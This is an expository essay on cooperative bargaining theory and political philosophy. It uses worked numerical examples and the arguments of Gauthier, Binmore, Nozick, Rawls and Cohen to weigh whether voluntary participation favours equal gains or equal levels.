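# Voluntary participation as an argument for equal gains over equal levels

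## Equal gains, equal levels and the right to refuse

People, companies and states can often produce more together than apart, but they must agree on how to divide what they produce. Cooperative bargaining theory, a branch of economics that grew out of a 1950 paper by John Nash, compares rules for such divisions. Some of these rules are egalitarian, which can mean equalizing either what each party gains by agreeing or how well off each party ends up. If the parties start from unequal positions, no division does both.

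The right to refuse seems to count against equalizing final positions. A party that would do well on its own may do better by walking away than by accepting an equal final position, and if it walks away, the others lose the benefits of the agreement too. One can therefore argue from voluntary participation for equalizing gains instead.

### One example, three divisions

Suppose two parties, A and B, can share 100 units if they agree. If they don't, A gets 60 and B gets 10. Under an agreement, each gets only its share of the 100, and a unit is worth the same to either party. What should an egalitarian propose?

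The obvious proposal is to give A and B 50 units each. A turns this down, because A gets 60 by refusing. B is then back at 10, so the refusal leaves A with 10 more units than the proposal would have and B with 40 fewer.

Another egalitarian might propose an equal split of only the 30 units that cooperation adds, since the parties would have 70 between them anyway. Each party then gains 15, and they end at (75, 25). Both do better than they would by refusing.

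A compromise is to keep equal final positions as the aim but move towards them only as far as A will accept. A will not accept less than 60, so the outcome is (60, 40), which leaves A no better or worse off than it would be without the agreement.

A *party* is any person, group, company or state whose agreement the others seek. Its *level* is how well off it ends up. Its *fallback* is the level it would have if it refused or if the parties reached no agreement, which is 60 for A and 10 for B. Its *gain* is its level under the agreement minus its fallback, so A's gain from the 50–50 split is −10. The *surplus* is the total available under agreement minus the sum of the fallbacks, here 100 − 70 = 30. The *participation constraint*, which economists also call individual rationality, is the condition that no party ends below its fallback.

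An agreement needs everyone's consent, but any single party can bring about the fallback by refusing. The constraint rests on this asymmetry, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in his survey, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

A party's fallback is often its *status quo*, meaning what it has before any agreement, but the two can differ. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays in force, but the accession process ends, so the country loses its current prospect of membership. Its fallback may therefore be worse than its status quo. People can also dispute which status quo should count, and a party can use threats to make another's fallback worse.

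### The three rules in general

Let T be the total that n parties can share, and let dᵢ be the fallback of party i. Assume for now that the parties can divide T in any way.

The *equal-levels rule* gives every party T/n, whatever the fallbacks.

The *equal-gains rule* gives party i its fallback plus an equal share of the surplus, dᵢ + (T − D)/n, where D is the sum of the fallbacks. The rule goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977).

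The *constrained equal-levels rule* gives party i either its fallback or a common level λ, whichever is larger, with λ set so that the shares add up to T. To find λ, one raises the poorest party's share until it equals the next poorest party's, then raises both together, and so on until the surplus runs out. With two parties, if the gap between the fallbacks is at least as large as the surplus, the poorer party gets the whole surplus. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2019) derive this in the course of a proof in *Welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems and convex games*. In the example the gap is 50 and the surplus is 30, so B gets all 30 units and λ is 40.

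The term "egalitarian solution" can mislead here. Bargaining theorists use it for the equal-gains rule, although that rule preserves every difference between the fallbacks, so A is 50 units ahead of B with or without the agreement. A paper on proportional bargaining rules by Saglam describes the egalitarian solution as the highest point at which all parties' utilities are equal, and credits it to the philosopher John Rawls. That describes equal levels, and it fits Kalai's equal-gains rule only where all the fallbacks are the same. Theorists often set every fallback to zero for convenience, which is harmless in many proofs but removes the difference between equal gains and equal levels. Dutta and Ray's *A Concept of Egalitarianism under Participation Constraints* (1989) uses "egalitarian solution" for something else, the most equal final levels that people will accept when they believe in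 equality as a social goal but act on selfish preferences.

Equal gains and equal levels both need a scale for comparing the parties. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, doubling the Union's payoff numbers moves the tariff under the equal-gains rule from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the Union's preferences stay the same. Other rules, including those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, need no such scale. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) traces the divide to whether utility is seen as a meaningless number or as something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

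### When equal levels and consent conflict

The conflict in the example arises only in some cases. Under the equal-levels rule every party ends at T/n, so some party i falls below its fallback dᵢ exactly when T/n is less than the largest fallback. The other fallbacks matter only through their effect on T.

In the example T/n is 50 and the largest fallback is 60, so A refuses. If the total were 1,000 and the fallbacks stayed the same, equal levels would give each party 500, and A would do better by signing than by refusing, which would get it 60. A's choice changes at a total of 120, where an equal share equals A's fallback.

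| Total | Surplus | Equal levels | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | (40, 40), A refuses | (65, 15) | (60, 20) |
| 100 | 30 | (50, 50), A refuses | (75, 25) | (60, 40) |
| 120 | 50 | (60, 60) | (85, 35) | (60, 60) |
| 1,000 | 930 | (500, 500) | (525, 475) | (500, 500) |

Equivalently, equal levels respects the participation constraint only if the surplus is large enough to raise every other party to the highest fallback. For A and B, that takes 50 units. If the surplus is smaller, equal levels splits the shortfall equally between them. At a total of 100, the surplus is 20 units too small, so each party ends up 10 units below A's fallback of 60, and A is worse off than without the agreement.

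From a total of 120 upwards, the equal-levels rule and the constrained rule give the same division. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2022), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, note that the two rules coincide exactly when equal levels makes nobody worse off. Equal gains still gives A 50 units more than B. At a total of 1,000 it gives (525, 475), while the other two rules give each party 500. That difference of 25 units each is a much smaller share of what each party receives than it was at a total of 100. A would accept 500, so A's power to refuse can't justify the 50-unit gap here, and choosing (525, 475) requires some other reason.

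With more parties, a single strong one is enough to prevent voluntary agreement on equal levels. Calleja and his co-authors give an example with four parties whose starting points are 1, 3, 8 and 0, and a surplus of 8. The total is 20, so equal levels puts everyone at 5. Three parties gain, but the one that started at 8 loses 3 and, in their words, "has no incentive to cooperate". Equal gains adds 2 to each, for final levels of 3, 5, 10 and 2. The constrained rule leaves the richest party at 8 and brings the other three up to 4. The surplus would have to be at least 20 for equal levels to leave none of the four worse off.

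Moulin (2002) gives a more familiar case in *Fair Distribution*, a textbook chapter. Teresa, a pianist, earned $50,000 a year and David, a violinist, $100,000 before they formed a full-time duo. Moulin treats these salaries as what each gives up by joining. The duo is worth forming if it brings in more than $150,000, but an equal split satisfies David only if it brings in at least $200,000. If it brings in $180,000, an equal split leaves David $10,000 a year worse off than before. Equal gains would pay Teresa $65,000 and David $115,000, while the constrained rule would pay her $80,000 and him the $100,000 he had before. Equal pay therefore breaks up a worthwhile duo exactly when its income is between $150,000 and $200,000, a range as wide as the difference between the two salaries.

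All this assumes that the parties can transfer units among themselves without loss. If they can't, the highest level they could all reach together replaces T/n in the comparison with the largest fallback.

### The argument from voluntary participation

With the condition in hand, one can state the argument for equal gains as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Consent:** An agreement on how to share the benefits of cooperation needs the consent of every party.
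2. **Refusal:** A party refuses any agreement that would leave it below its fallback.
3. **Conflict:** The equal-levels rule can leave a party below its fallback.
4. **Only gains:** Among egalitarian rules, only the equal-gains rule avoids this.
5. **Conclusion:** So egalitarians who need the consent of every party should equalize gains, not levels.

Conflict follows from arithmetic, so nobody needs to dispute it. But it concerns only what can happen, and whether it does happen depends on the condition on T/n. If the benefits of cooperation are large compared with what the strongest party could get alone, the premise is still true in general but is irrelevant to the case at hand. The other premises are all open to dispute.

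Consent is false of many of the divisions that people care about. In Moulin's chapter, a "benevolent dictator" does the dividing. Moulin's examples are the manager of a firm, the parents in a family and the judge in a lawsuit, who can all decide without everyone's agreement. The premise fits a treaty or a business partnership better than a tax system. It also has two possible meanings, and either can be true without the other. "Needs" may mean that the agreement won't come about without A, which is a fact about A's power, or that it would be wrong to impose the agreement on A, which is a moral claim.

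The claim that parties will refuse an agreement that lowers their level is a claim about behaviour, and it holds for parties who care only about their own level. But A might accept 50 out of a concern for equality. The premise also doesn't rule out that B will find 25 against 75 insulting and refuse an agreement that would have raised its level. How much the premise demands also depends on how the fallback is set. If A got its 60 by taking it from B last year, B may deny that A's gain should be measured from 60.

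The compromise division, (60, 40), challenges Only gains more than it challenges the argument's other premises. It leaves neither party below its fallback, yet it comes from a rule that aims at equal levels. The participation constraint excludes rather little, since A can receive anything from 60 to 90, with B taking the rest. Equal gains picks the midpoint of that range, and constrained equal levels picks the end nearest to equality. A defender of the argument therefore has to say what is wrong with (60, 40). The defender might say that A gains nothing from this division and so has no reason to sign. Or the defender might say that a party whose cooperation helps to produce the surplus is owed a share of it, but this reply relies on a principle of fairness as well as on the need for consent. An opponent will answer that giving A one extra unit would resolve the worry about signing, and will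 ask for an argument for the fairness principle.

The step from the premises to the conclusion can also be disputed. Someone who believes in equal levels may accept that A will refuse (50, 50) and that refusal leaves B with only 10, yet still blame A rather than the division. On this view, the premises show what B can get A to agree to, but not whether that is what B should have.

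## The case that free agreement calls for equal gains

Anyone who defends equal gains by appealing to the right to refuse has to explain what is wrong with (60, 40), since A loses nothing by accepting it. Most of the explanations come from three writers on the social contract, Robert Nozick, David Gauthier and Ken Binmore. None of them holds exactly the equal-gains rule. Nozick objects to imposing any such rule, Gauthier equalizes something close to gains, and Binmore equalizes gains after weighting them. But each thinks a party may judge proposed terms by what they add to the position it would otherwise have had, and so may object even to terms that leave it no worse off.

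### Whose willingness sets the terms?

Nozick's target is John Rawls's difference principle, which requires a society to arrange its institutions so that its worst-off group does at least as well as the worst-off group would under any other arrangement. Rawls defends the principle partly by appeal to consent. Nobody could have a satisfactory life without cooperation, he argues, so the division of its benefits should win the willing cooperation of everyone, including the less well situated, and only reasonable terms can do that. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, agrees that the difference principle would win over the worse endowed, who could hardly propose better terms for themselves. He asks why the better endowed should be willing too. (By "better endowed" he means people who can produce more of economic value, whether or not they were born with the ability.)

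Both groups gain by cooperating with each other, so the existence of gains can't explain why the principle favours one group. The size of the gains might. To measure it, one could compare what people have under general cooperation either with what they would have if nobody cooperated, or with what they would have if the better endowed cooperated only among themselves and the worse endowed did the same. Nozick prefers the second comparison, because if people can't agree on terms for everyone, those who can agree with each other will still cooperate.

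The choice of baseline greatly affects the numbers. Let A be the better endowed as a group and B the worse endowed. Suppose they would have 20 and 5 with no cooperation, 60 and 10 if each group cooperated internally, and 100 between them if everyone cooperated. Measured from no cooperation, the surplus is 75, and equal gains would give (57.5, 42.5). A would refuse, since its members can have 60 without B. Measured from cooperation within each group, the surplus is 30, and equal gains would give (75, 25), as before. So anyone who cares about the terms A will accept has reason to follow Nozick here.

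Nozick suspects that the worse endowed gain more from general cooperation, because the better endowed include the people who come up with inventions and new methods of production, though he gives no figures. He denies that the better endowed should therefore get more than free exchange already gives them. Instead, he expresses "deep suspicion" of constraints that, in the name of fairness, give still more to those who already benefit most. An advocate of equal gains can use this complaint, but can't cite Nozick in support of the transfers to the better endowed that equal gains would require.

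Nozick restates Rawls's terms as an offer from the worse endowed: "We'll cooperate with you only if we get as much as possible." He then has the better endowed make the same demand, finds it outrageous, and asks why the original isn't outrageous too. In the running example, B's demand leads to (60, 40) and A's to (90, 10), with equal gains halfway between them. The problem with (60, 40) is that, like (90, 10), it is the best deal one side could get and the worst the other could accept.

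The two demands are symmetrical only in gains, though. Each person asks for as much as possible, but A starts at 60 and B at 10, and an egalitarian about levels thinks this difference justifies treating them differently. Rawls would add that nobody deserves the endowments that produce it.

Nozick responds that people make goods and have claims on what they make; goods don't fall from heaven like manna. He grants that if they did, and nobody had a claim to any of them, people who couldn't make threats or hold out would plausibly agree to the difference principle. He then imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who have worked alone on separate islands and learn by radio that some have done much better than others. Nozick thinks each is entitled to what he has produced, and he doesn't see how cooperation could change that. Readers who think a starving Crusoe has a claim on the others won't accept that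 the 60 is A's to keep.

A can make this complaint even when equal levels leaves A better off. When the total is 1,000, equal levels takes A from 60 to 500 and B from 10 to 500, and A can still ask why B should gain 50 more. Gläser (2023), in *Nozick on the difference principle*, takes up Nozick's more specific charge that the difference principle unfairly favours the worse endowed. Gläser observes that other commentators have concentrated on Nozick's attack on "patterned" principles, which make shares follow some feature such as need or merit. That attack would also count against a rule of equal gains, so only the charge of favouritism helps the case for that rule.

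### What each side concedes

Gauthier turned the complaint into a rule. In "Justice and Natural Endowment" (1974) he measured each party's benefit against what they would have without an agreement, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he worked out how rational parties would divide benefits measured this way. He thinks a perfect market would need no morality, since people pursuing their own gain there would benefit one another anyway. Where the market fails, he writes, "cooperation provides a visible hand" (quoted in the essay *Glaucon's Problem*), so the parties have to divide only what cooperation adds.

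They begin from their fallbacks, although Gauthier doesn't let a party count anything it got by taking advantage of the others. Each then claims the most it could have without pushing anyone else below their fallback. A claims 90 and B claims 40. The claims add up to 130 and there are only 100 units, so somebody has to concede. Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what the party had at stake:

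relative concession = (claim − level) / (claim − fallback)

A party's relative concession ranges from 0, if it gets its whole claim, to 1, if it is left at its fallback. Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, selects the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. At (60, 40), A's relative concession is 1 and B's is 0. At (75, 25), each gives up 15 of the 30 units it could have gained, so both concede one half, and any other division would make one of them concede more.

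Gauthier argues that A would hold out for this because each party wants to concede as little as it can and knows that the other is just as rational. Neither can expect the other to make a concession that it would refuse to make itself, so neither will concede proportionately more. A can therefore object to (60, 40) without appealing to fairness, because A would do all the conceding and it would not be rational to agree to that. The step from equal rationality to equal concessions is weak, however. Rational parties may differ in how long they can wait, for example, and a party that needs to settle quickly may have good reason to concede more. Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his theory by 1993, though in 2013 he was still defending a rule that maximizes the smallest relative benefit.

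In the example, Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession gives the same result as the equal-gains rule, but only because A and B can transfer units without loss. Each could therefore gain up to the whole surplus, so equal fractions of their possible gains are equal amounts. Suppose cooperation could instead raise A by up to 40 units or B by up to 20, and each unit of gain B gives up yields two for A. Gauthier's rule then gives each party half of its possible gain, 20 for A and 10 for B, for levels of (80, 20). Equal gains would give each of them 13⅓ units, for levels of about (73, 23). Gauthier's rule widens the gap between them from 50 to 60 because A could gain more from cooperation.

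Using fractions lets Gauthier avoid comparing A's units with B's, because doubling all of A's payoff numbers doubles both the top and bottom of A's fraction and leaves the outcome the same. With two parties, his rule is the one that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed. But anyone who thinks the units can be compared will see A gaining twice as much as B, and is unlikely to call their gains equal.

Gauthier's principle doesn't guarantee even equal relative gains. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) notes that the principle requires equal relative advantage only under certain assumptions, and that more of these are needed than Gauthier originally thought. Without them, the principle only requires making the smallest relative benefit as large as possible, which is how Koons (1994) states Gauthier's definition of justice.

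### Agreements without an enforcer

Binmore starts from Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose terms without knowing which person they will be, and asks what happens if nobody can enforce their choice. He develops the argument in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005). He offers it to explain how humans came to have their sense of fairness, not to prove that they ought to have it.

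Binmore (2006) summarizes his theory of fairness in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. He imagines a society of two, Adam and Eve, who want to improve on their current arrangements. Because they will deal with each other indefinitely, each can punish cheating by withdrawing cooperation, so they can sustain a bargain without police or courts. The folk theorem implies that, if they care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible arrangement that both prefer to the present one. Many arrangements meet this condition, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to pick one. On his account, people settle on what they would have agreed to if they hadn't known who they would be.

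Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, retells an example of Binmore's in which Adam and Eve want to meet in one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places matter most:

| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
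| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 29 |

Behind the veil, each has an even chance of being Adam or Eve. If an outside authority will enforce whatever they choose, they should choose location 8, which has the highest average payoff. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned this way and arrived at utilitarianism.

Without an authority to enforce the agreement, nothing binds people to the choice they made behind the veil, which was only a pretence. A person who finds she is Eve gains 16 from location 8 while Adam gains 36, so she would like to go back behind the veil and choose again. At location 6 each of them gains 24, so neither has reason to want the other's place or to reopen the deal.

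Harsanyi and Rawls both rule out this move by assuming that people will honour the hypothetical agreement, which Rawls grounds in a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore calls this assumption wishful thinking and points to experiments with the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. When people play it for money, nearly all of them are betraying their partners after about ten rounds. This is good evidence against relying on duty in a laboratory game, but weaker evidence about people who have lived together for years. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, presents his requirement as an extension of what Rawls called the "strains of commitment", the concern that people may be unable to live with the terms they have accepted. If one takes that concern to its limit, people must have reasons of their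 own to go along with everything about the agreement, including the procedure for reaching it.

Under this argument, an agreement must do more than leave no one worse off. Eve gets 18 at location 8 and would get 2 if she and Adam failed to meet, so she would certainly turn up, but she would still contest the choice of place.

Binmore's general rule also lets a society weight the parties differently:

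Adam's gain / Adam's weight = Eve's gain / Eve's weight

With equal weights, this is the equal-gains rule. If A had a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, A would gain 20 of their 30 units and B would gain 10, so they would end at (80, 20). Binmore describes the rule as Rawls's difference principle applied to weighted gains instead of levels.

Binmore's argument up to this point needs other assumptions besides the absence of an enforcer. Either party must be able to reopen the deal with little effort or loss, and the two must share a standard for comparing their positions. That standard must also compare gains, which Binmore ensures by setting the zero of each person's scale at the current arrangement.

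The conclusion depends mostly on the choice of zero. If A and B are at (75, 25), someone who compares gains finds the two positions equally good, at 15 each, and leaves the deal alone. Someone who compares levels would much rather be A, so whoever turns out to be B will keep asking to reopen the deal until A is down to 60 and would leave rather than accept less. If people compare levels, then, the absence of an enforcer leads to (60, 40), the constrained equal-levels division, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

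Binmore's reason for comparing gains is empirical. In experiments on fairness, social psychologists found that people share a surplus so that each person's gain is proportional to that person's worth. Some of his other evidence fits equal levels about as well. He reports that surviving hunter-gatherer societies share food on markedly equal terms, and that in some of them a person may grab food from someone who the group agrees has more than a fair share. When people start from similar positions, equal gains lead to roughly equal levels, so this practice can't show which of the two people are aiming for.

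The weights need not be equal either. Binmore suggests that people first based them on degrees of kinship and later extended them to strangers by convention. He also suggests that the weights drift over time until the fair outcome matches the one that hard bargaining would produce. Rational bargainers with equal power would choose location 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20, so the weights should drift towards 3 to 2. A division that gives Adam 50% more than Eve would then count as fair. Binmore accepts this because he thinks fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. Ślepowroński objects that the theory allows very unequal outcomes and could be used to undermine the egalitarian policies that Binmore wants it to support.

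### Some gain or the same gain

The case for equal gains conflates the claim that each party must gain something with the claim that each must gain the same amount. The need for consent nearly establishes the first claim, since a party that gains nothing would be put off if negotiating took even a little effort. But both parties gain something under (61, 39) and under (89, 11), so the need for consent doesn't establish that their gains must be equal.

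To get from there to (75, 25), a defender needs a further premise, such as Gauthier's claim that equally rational parties concede equally, or Binmore's assumption that people compare gains when they decide whether to reopen a deal. Someone who accepts A's right to walk away can still deny both premises, and it is possible to support equal gains without giving that right any weight. A judge dividing the $180,000 that Moulin's duo earns might award Teresa and David equal gains because neither could have earned the extra $30,000 without the other, even if a contract obliged them both to keep playing.

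## The case for equal levels even when some would refuse

The same judge could instead order Teresa and David to take $90,000 each. David earned more than that before he joined the duo and would leave if he could, but the contract would keep him playing. John Rawls and the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen give reasons for thinking that his wish to leave should not count against equal pay. What a party could get by leaving shows how much power it has, but they deny that this settles what the others owe it.

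### Reciprocity measured from equality

Rawls doesn't hold the equal-levels rule in its strict form. His difference principle allows inequalities that help the worst off, so he would prefer (75, 55) to (50, 50). But if the total is fixed at 100 and the parties can divide it in any way, whatever one receives comes from the other, and his principle then gives (50, 50). (He compares people's shares of "primary goods", such as income, wealth and basic liberties, and not their utility.)

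Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, imagines people choosing terms on behalf of two groups, the more and the less advantaged. They regard all citizens as free and equal, so they start from equal division and ask what could justify leaving it. They accept any inequality that improves everyone's position, and they stop at the point beyond which one group can gain only if the other loses. Rawls calls the stretch beyond that point the conflict segment. With 100 units to share, they stop at (50, 50). The equal-gains division, (75, 25), lies well inside the conflict segment, because moving there from (50, 50) takes 25 units from B and gives them to A.

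A defender of equal gains will reply that (75, 25) is reciprocal too, since each party gains 15 from the agreement. Rawls admits he hasn't shown that his condition of reciprocity is the only appropriate one, though he finds it hard to imagine another. Equal gains is another such condition, so he needs a reason for measuring gains from equality.

Rawls's reason, which he would also give Nozick, is that nobody deserves a better start in life. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considers a society that can do the best it can for either the more fortunate group or the less fortunate one, but not both. It clearly shouldn't choose the more fortunate. A compromise that gave some weight to that group's gains for their own sake would "favor the more fortunate twice over". He thinks the better off should regard themselves as already compensated by advantages that nobody had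 a prior claim to. Equal gains is open to a similar complaint, since it preserves A's lead of 50 units and also gives A half of the surplus.

A might answer that it earned its 60. Rawls agrees that people who do what a fair scheme rewards are entitled to the reward. But this kind of entitlement depends on the scheme's rules, so it can't help anyone choose between schemes.

How much A has already received from cooperation depends on which of Nozick's two baselines we use. If A's members would have only 20 with no cooperation at all, (50, 50) makes them 30 units better off. But they can still get 60 by cooperating among themselves, and reminding them of what they owe to cooperation in general won't stop them from leaving. A follower of Rawls can say that A's members acquired their skills and property under institutions that B helped to maintain, so the 60 isn't A's achievement alone. This is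 plausible when A and B are classes in one society, but much less so for David, whose $100,000 salary owed nothing to Teresa.

### Who must be able to keep the agreement

Rawls's second argument rests on the strains of commitment, an idea Binmore used to support equal gains. People behind the veil of ignorance choose once, for life, so they can agree in good faith only if they have reason to think they could keep the agreement whatever position they ended up in. They therefore focus mainly on the worst position, because the people in it will find the agreement hardest to keep.

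In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls describes two reactions to excessive strain. Some people become resentful and are ready to protest violently when they get the chance. Others withdraw into their own social world and stop regarding the society's principles as theirs. Both groups can weaken the society without leaving it.

Rawls recognizes that the better off may also be dissatisfied, and even expects them to be the most likely to press for new terms, since they more often hold positions of power and can gain by moving further into the conflict segment. But he thinks pressing for new terms would show how strongly they are tempted, not that the existing terms demand too much of them. He hopes people who grow up under the difference principle will see themselves as already fortunate and will value the trust that comes from not bargaining endlessly over their shares.

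This leaves a gap when a party can refuse to join. Rawls grants that people who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may find change hard, but adds that they will know they couldn't have kept their position anyway. A, however, can keep its position, because it gets 60 by refusing. In a 1974 reply to critics, which Cohen quotes, Rawls dismissed the strain of moving from a privileged place in an unjust society to a lesser place in a just one as irrelevant to his test, which is about people brought up under the principles. The test may therefore show that equal levels would last once a society had established them, but it doesn't show how to get A to join.

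The strains of commitment may not count as heavily against equal gains as against utilitarianism, which was Rawls's target. Utilitarianism could push B below its fallback of 10 if A gained enough. Equal gains never does this, and at (75, 25) B has more than twice its fallback. B may still find it hard to live with an agreement that gives A three times as much, but only if B compares its level with A's. Whether Binmore's Eve would reopen her deal with Adam depended on the same assumption.

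### Citing one's own refusal

Cohen's argument applies directly to a party that can leave. His lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) begin with the British government's 1988 decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut could argue that inequalities are justified when they make the worst off better off, and that talented rich people produce more at 40% than they would at 60%, which benefits the worst off. They could conclude that the government shouldn't restore the 60% rate.

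Cohen doesn't dispute the facts, and he accepts a version of the moral premise. He asks whether the argument still works as a justification when a rich person presents it to a poor one. His model is an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

A friend of the family could offer this argument as sensible advice. The kidnapper discredits himself by offering it, even though the premises and logic are the same, because he is the one making the second premise true and couldn't justify that if the parents asked him to.

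Cohen doesn't claim that high earners are as bad as kidnappers. He claims that they too make a premise of their own argument true, since most of them could work as hard at 60% as at 40% and would still be much better off than other people. Three outcomes are possible in the tax case, and they match three outcomes in the two-party example:

| In Cohen's tax case | In the two-party example | B's level |
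|---|---|---|
| The rich work hard at 60% tax | A signs for an equal level | 50 |
| The rich work hard at 40% tax | A signs, but only for 60 | 40 |
| The rich work less at 60% tax | A refuses | 10 |

The incentive argument compares only the last two outcomes, and the poor do better under the one with the lower tax. The first outcome is best for the poor, but the rich rule it out.

A mediator can therefore tell B to accept (60, 40), because A won't sign for less than 60 and B would have only 10 without an agreement. But A can't justify the terms to B in the same way. B will ask why A won't sign for 50, which would leave A no worse off than B, and "because I would refuse" only restates the refusal that B is asking A to justify.

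A would have a better answer if working with B were unusually exhausting. A's 50 units would then overstate how well off it is, and extra pay would make the two more equal. Cohen accepts this but doubts that many highly paid people could truthfully claim it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggested to him that some people may be unable to perform as well without a large reward, much as some runners need competition to reach their fastest times. Cohen conceded that he hadn't ruled this out. If it were true on a large scale, he says, equality might remain a tenable value but would have to be modified to serve as a policy goal.

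A could also claim a right, which Cohen grants, to favour its own interests to some extent. But if A refuses (50, 50), it gains 10 units and B loses 40, so A would have to count each of its own units as worth more than four of B's. Holding out for 60 within an agreement is easier to excuse, since B loses only the 10 units that A gains. The same excuse would let A hold out for 90, because each further unit also moves from B to A, so anyone who accepts it has to say where it stops applying.

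The last answer is that the 60 belongs to A. Cohen says that his objection no longer applies if the rich add that they deserve their rewards or, as Nozick would say, are entitled to them. He rejects these claims, but not in these lectures, so his argument does not refute Nozick's position. It does show that a party that cites only its power to refuse has given the others no justification, and that an appeal to entitlement would have to be justified independently of that power.

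*Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) objects that Cohen overlooks the difference between incentives that people demand and incentives that others offer them, and that offers fit the ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If B proposed (60, 40) without prompting, A would have made no demand to justify. Cohen's side can reply that B was being generous if A would have accepted 50, but if A would have refused, B was responding to a demand that A didn't need to state.

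### What is just and what to do about a refusal

The obvious objection is that even if equal levels is the correct principle, insisting on it can leave the worst off, whom it is designed to help, with less than other rules would. If B insists on (50, 50) and A leaves, B has 10, when it could have had 25 under equal gains or 40 under the constrained rule.

Cohen agrees that insisting would often be a mistake. Parents should usually pay the kidnapper, and a government should sometimes keep taxes on high earners low. But he calls such a policy "damage limitation", and says those who adopt it are dealing with other people's injustice and haven't achieved justice.

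Cohen distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is acceptable if it helps the worst off given what the talented intend to do. On the strict reading, it must be necessary to help the worst off whatever anyone intends. A doctor who could earn £40,000, but whose needs and burdens would justify only £15,000, would take the £15,000 if she lived by the strict principle. In A's case, the strict reading gives (50, 50). The lax reading takes A's refusal as fixed and gives (60, 40), the same division as the constrained equal-levels rule. Cohen thinks only the strict reading states a principle of justice, though he would often follow the lax one in practice.

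The distinction became central to his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), which contrasts principles of justice with "rules of regulation", rules that a society adopts for their effects. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a blog post about the book, notes that it essentially reprints the lecture. The post recalls an exchange in which the blogger told Cohen that the difference principle was merely a compromise with injustice, and Cohen replied that he thought so too.

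A principle still affects what its supporters do even if they set it aside whenever a powerful party objects. Someone who accepts A's extra units only to secure its cooperation will want to give A as few as possible, and so will prefer (60, 40) to (75, 25). That person will also treat the terms as provisional. If A's fallback dropped to 45, A would have reason to accept (50, 50), and B could ask for it, whereas the equal-gains rule would still give A 67.5 and B 32.5. The risk of ending up with 10 is therefore a good reason for B to compromise, but it favours the equal-gains compromise only if A would reject (60, 40).

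### Enforcement and exit

Sometimes B needn't compromise, because equal levels can be enforced. People who vote against a tax, for example, still have to pay it. Enforcement changes what a party gets if it refuses. If a state could collect 10 of the 60 units that A would make on its own, A would be left with 50 and would gain nothing by rejecting (50, 50). If the state could collect more, A would do better to sign. The participation constraint would still apply, but it would no longer rule out equal levels.

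However, a state can tax income more easily than it can compel effort. The rich people in Cohen's example cannot veto the 60% rate, but they can take longer holidays or go home at five instead of six. Others can emigrate. Cohen mentions the argument that Britain must raise academics' pay or lose them to foreign universities. He notes that academics who make this argument tend to say "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad." Because no government can prevent all such choices by law, he thinks the strict difference principle also needs an ethos, a shared habit of not taking as much as one's bargaining power allows.

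An ethos of this kind is hardest to find between countries. In the 1960s and 1970s, British governments shaped some of their economic policies to placate bankers in Zurich, and Cohen says nobody would have thought it appropriate to ask those bankers to behave differently. His demand for justification applies among members of one community, and he leaves open how far a community extends. Rawls, in a passage Cohen cites, doubts that a society of states has enough cohesion to support the difference principle. Their arguments therefore apply least between countries, where a party can leave most easily.

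Effective enforcement can bring about equal levels without A's agreement, so consent is no longer needed in practice, but A may still say that imposing them without it is wrong. Rawls answers that everyone has a natural duty to comply with existing just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have consented. The duty to help create just arrangements that don't yet exist is weaker, and holds at least when people can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". If A is already part of a just scheme, it should therefore comply, but if it is still deciding whether to join one, it can argue that 10 units is too much.

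### The weak can refuse too

B also has to consent, and B may refuse some offers that are better than its fallback. Cohen argues that poor people could rationally vote for the higher tax even if they believed it would make them poorer, because they may care about their self-respect and about not collaborating with something they think is unfair. He points out that low-paid workers often strike for so long that higher wages could not make up for the pay they lose. In bargaining experiments, too, people often turn down low offers.

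Suppose B won't sign for less than a third of the total. It refuses (75, 25), so both parties get only their fallbacks, and each loses the 15 units that equal gains would have given it. B would sign at (60, 40). A rule that satisfies the strong party may therefore fail because the weak party refuses, even though the rule would leave both above their fallbacks.

The supporter of equal gains can answer that B's refusal is harder to sustain than A's. A gains 10 units by refusing (50, 50), while B loses 15 by refusing (75, 25) and has less to live on while it holds out. A may also be too proud to accept terms that give B the whole surplus. If A won't accept less than 65 and B won't accept less than 40, no division of 100 units satisfies them both.

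## The case for equal levels as far as consent allows

Suppose pride plays no part, and A and B will each accept any agreement that leaves them no worse off than their fallbacks. An egalitarian can then still aim for equal levels and get as close to them as A's consent allows. On this view, A's right to refuse limits how equal the division can be, but it is no reason to equalize something else.

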